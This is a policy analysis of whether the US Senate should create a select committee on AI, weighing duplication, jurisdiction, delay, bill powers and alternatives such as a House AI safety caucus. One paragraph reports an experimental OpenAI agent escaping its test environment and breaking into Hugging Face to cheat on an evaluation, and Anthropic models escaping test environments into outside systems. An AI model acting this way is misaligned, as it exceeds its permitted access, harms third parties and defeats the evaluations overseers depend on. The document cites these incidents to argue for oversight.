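Congress already duplicates a lot of work. Bullis found dozens of AI bills, and the tracker by Hendrix and Jackson sorts the many technology investigations lawmakers want into ten categories. A company with a serious safety incident could plausibly hear from the Senate Commerce, Judiciary, Armed Services and Intelligence committees, plus their House counterparts.

A select committee would add another committee working on AI. Executives have time to prepare for another hearing, but the Senate has few staff who can read a model evaluation, and requesting and studying the same documents for two committees would waste their time.

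The standing committees can reduce duplication without a new body. In early December Cantwell asked the Republican chairs of Banking and Commerce, Tim Scott and Cruz, to hold a joint public hearing with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on December 17, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing* (2026). One hearing would let both committees question Lutnick about a subject over which neither has full jurisdiction. Both chairs must agree to it, which should be easier to arrange in January, when Democrats hold all the chairs. But a joint hearing lasts a day, and someone would still have to follow up on the testimony.

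A resolution could help by requiring the select committee to share its transcripts and documents with the standing committees and to invite their members to its hearings. It couldn't realistically stop a standing committee from holding a separate inquiry, since those committees get their authority from the Senate's rules. Some overlap is also useful, because if the select committee's members grew too close to the industry, senators on other committees could still ask harder questions.

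### Would the chairs lose years of work?

A new committee would set back these senators' AI bills less than they fear, at least procedurally. Every bill that hasn't passed dies when this Congress ends on January 3, so their bills will have to start again whether or not there is a new committee. If the Senate is going to change who handles AI, the start of a Congress is the least disruptive time to do it.

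Committee staff still have their knowledge and their drafts, and senators still have the understandings they reached with the other party. A new committee could borrow the staff and the drafts. The understandings are harder to transfer, because a Republican who agreed to a definition with one chair may not feel bound by it when a different chair takes over the bill.

Cruz's objection is much stronger against the version Gallego described on November 24, in which a select committee would write the laws itself, than against the proposal in the letter. Under the letter, the new committee would "complement" the others, and nothing would have to move.

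The existing arrangement is also open to question. Cruz chaired Commerce for two years and personally took part in the most promising safety talks, but did not get a bill. He therefore can't cite a law on frontier models as evidence that the present committees are handling the subject well. This doesn't prove him wrong, because a new committee would have met the same disagreements.

Committee chairs have usually won this kind of argument. In 2004 the national commission on the September 11 attacks complained that leaders of the Department of Homeland Security had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees, and it asked each chamber to make one committee responsible for overseeing the department. The Senate gave most of that oversight to a single committee but left the Coast Guard and airport security with Commerce and customs revenue with Finance. An AI resolution that took bills from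 several chairs would probably end up with similar exceptions.

Reserving seats for members of the affected committees would ease some of the resentment, especially if each chair could recommend who filled them. But chairs still wouldn't have to act on the new committee's advice. A chair who thinks the select committee is competing for credit can decline to schedule its proposals, and no founding resolution can create the goodwill that would prevent this.

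### Would setting it up cause delay?

Setting up a select committee would cause delay, though mainly to the committee's own work. The Watergate committee held its first public hearing a little over three months after the Senate created it, and the Church committee took more than seven months. At that pace, if the Senate adopted an AI resolution in late January 2027, the first public hearing would fall between early May and mid-September. Senators could save time by agreeing on the members and a staff director before the vote, and by starting with people who already have security clearances.

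The standing committees could keep working in the meantime. The resolution could state that they need not wait for the select committee before holding hearings or voting on bills.

The more serious danger is that senators would wait anyway. A leader who doesn't want a difficult vote could say it would be irresponsible to act before the experts on the new committee had reported. Members who dislike Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill could use the same excuse instead of voting against it.

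Something like this may have happened after 2023. Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer* reported that in July of that year Schumer predicted an AI package within "months" and expected every committee to contribute its view of how AI affected its own subjects. Three years later there is no package. The main causes were disagreements over substance, but the long period of briefings and forums let senators stay busy with AI without deciding anything.

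An early deadline for recommendations would make the excuse harder to use. It would work better if Schumer publicly promised to hold at least one AI vote before the committee reported, and he could do that without a resolution.

### What if it can't write bills?

The chairs could ignore the new committee's recommendations, as they could ignore the 2024 roadmap. Giving the committee power over bills would fix that, but it would strengthen the chairs' objection about losing jurisdiction. The resolution therefore can't fully satisfy both the chairs and the senators who fear the committee would be powerless.

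The power matters less than it seems because senators can bypass committees. Under Rule XIV, a senator can introduce a bill and then object to the Senate's usual next steps, which puts the bill directly on the calendar, the list of business ready for the floor. The chair of an AI committee could do this with the committee's recommended text. Bringing the bill to a vote would still depend on Schumer and 60 senators, as it would for a bill the committee had formally approved.

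The drawback of this shortcut is that senators trust a bill more when a committee has debated and amended it. Cruz objected to Warner's bill in September partly because the Senate would have skipped that step. A compromise would be to send the select committee's text to the relevant standing committee for 60 days. If that committee did nothing, the bill would go to the calendar automatically. The chairs would keep their right to rewrite AI bills but could no longer block them by not acting. That seems better than giving the select committee full power over bills, since the chairs would give up much less and the resolution needs their votes.

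### Would it produce publicity without results?

This objection applies most to Hickenlooper's version of the committee, since he wants a "constant spotlight" and hopes it will help his party. AI already gets plenty of attention. A Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cited found that 91% of Americans think the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, and that 74% don't trust the leaders of AI companies, so a lack of public support is not what has kept Congress from acting. If hearings only make the public more worried about AI in general, they will add to the pressure that senators have so far withstood.

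Hearings could be much more useful if they uncovered specific facts. In July, without being told to, an experimental OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its own models escaped test environments and got into outside organizations' systems. A committee with subpoenas could find out how long each company took to notice, whether staff had seen warning signs, and whether anyone had argued for stopping the tests. Senators could use the answers to help decide, for instance, how quickly companies should have to report such incidents or whether outsiders should inspect the test environments.

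The resolution's wording can push the committee toward this sort of work. It could require a public report on each major incident the committee investigates, with the technical evidence attached where security allows, and could fund investigators before press staff. It can't stop members from giving speeches or turn a good report into law if 41 senators are determined to block the bill.

Republican Representative Thomas Massie is even more pessimistic. He doubts that Congress will ever "bite the hand that feeds it", meaning an industry that funds campaigns. His argument would apply equally to the Commerce Committee or any other committee, so it isn't a reason to prefer the existing ones. Industry money is a good reason to hold the hearings in public, where voters can compare senators' questions with their lists of donors.

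### What could the Senate do instead?

The Senate has other options that don't need four Republican votes to start. None would replace everything a select committee could do.

| Option | Votes needed to start | Subpoenas | Can send bills to the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing committees, led by Commerce | None | Yes | Yes |
| Group under the majority leader | None | No | No |
| House AI safety caucus | None | No | No |
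| New select committee | 60 to end debate | If the resolution allows | If the resolution allows |

**Leaving the work to the standing committees** is the quickest route to a bill. The Commerce Committee already oversees the agency that tests models, and Cantwell has a framework she could turn into legislative text. Members of different committees can also work together informally, as Cantwell and Mike Rounds, who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, did in their joint letter to the White House.

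The weakness of relying on the Commerce Committee is that AI has to compete for its time with airlines, railways, fisheries and telephone companies, and a plane crash can take over its schedule for weeks. Schumer could partly solve this by giving the committee more money for AI staff and setting a target date for a bill. But if he waited to see whether that worked, he would miss the January negotiations over committee seats, when Republicans have the most reason to agree to a select committee.

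As leader, Schumer could immediately set up a coordinating group of the main committee chairs. His spokesperson described months of work with the incoming chairs, which suggests that something similar already exists. The group would be good at spotting conflicts between bills, such as differing definitions of a frontier model, and the chairs would trust it because they would be its members.

A new group like the one Schumer led in 2023 would be much worse at finding things out. That group held three closed briefings for senators that summer, which Rounds said were meant to make them comfortable with AI so that "it's not a boogeyman". That is a poor aim for an investigation, though a reasonable one for a class. A new group couldn't issue subpoenas either, but Schumer could answer much of the criticism from Hickok and Rotenberg by publishing its agenda, its guest list and the documents guests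 supply.

A group of Democratic chairs also includes no Republicans. Schumer could invite some, as he did in 2023, but they would take part only at the invitation of the other party's leader. Republicans with their own seats, staff and right to start inquiries would have more reason to defend what the group produced.

On the day Hickenlooper published his letter, Representatives George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Such a caucus is a voluntary group of members with a shared interest. It can't compel testimony, and the House doesn't send it bills, so senators can't use it as a substitute for a committee of their own.

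In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) counted seven Republicans among the caucus's 26 founding members and thought the number notable because the White House opposes regulating AI. Including the three co-chairs, the total is eight Republicans out of 29.

The caucus's plans are sensible for a body with no powers. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), from Representative Whitesides's office, says the caucus will endorse bipartisan bills, connect congressional offices with outside experts, and bring in developers and officials to brief members after a serious incident. It also promises a role for members who don't sit on the committees that handle AI. Developers can decline to brief the caucus, so it may learn less about incidents that would embarrass them.

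The caucus's members are more promising than its mission statement. They include Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who with Beyer are behind the SAFE AI Act, and Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, who wrote the first draft of the FRONTIER Act. If they agreed on one text, the House could send the Senate a bipartisan bill, and senators would have less need for a new committee to write one.

Senators have had a more general AI caucus since 2019, which Martin Heinrich helped found and Rounds later co-chaired. Both men later joined Schumer's group, so the caucus was a useful way for them to learn the subject and get to know each other, but it gave them no way to make a company hand over its records.
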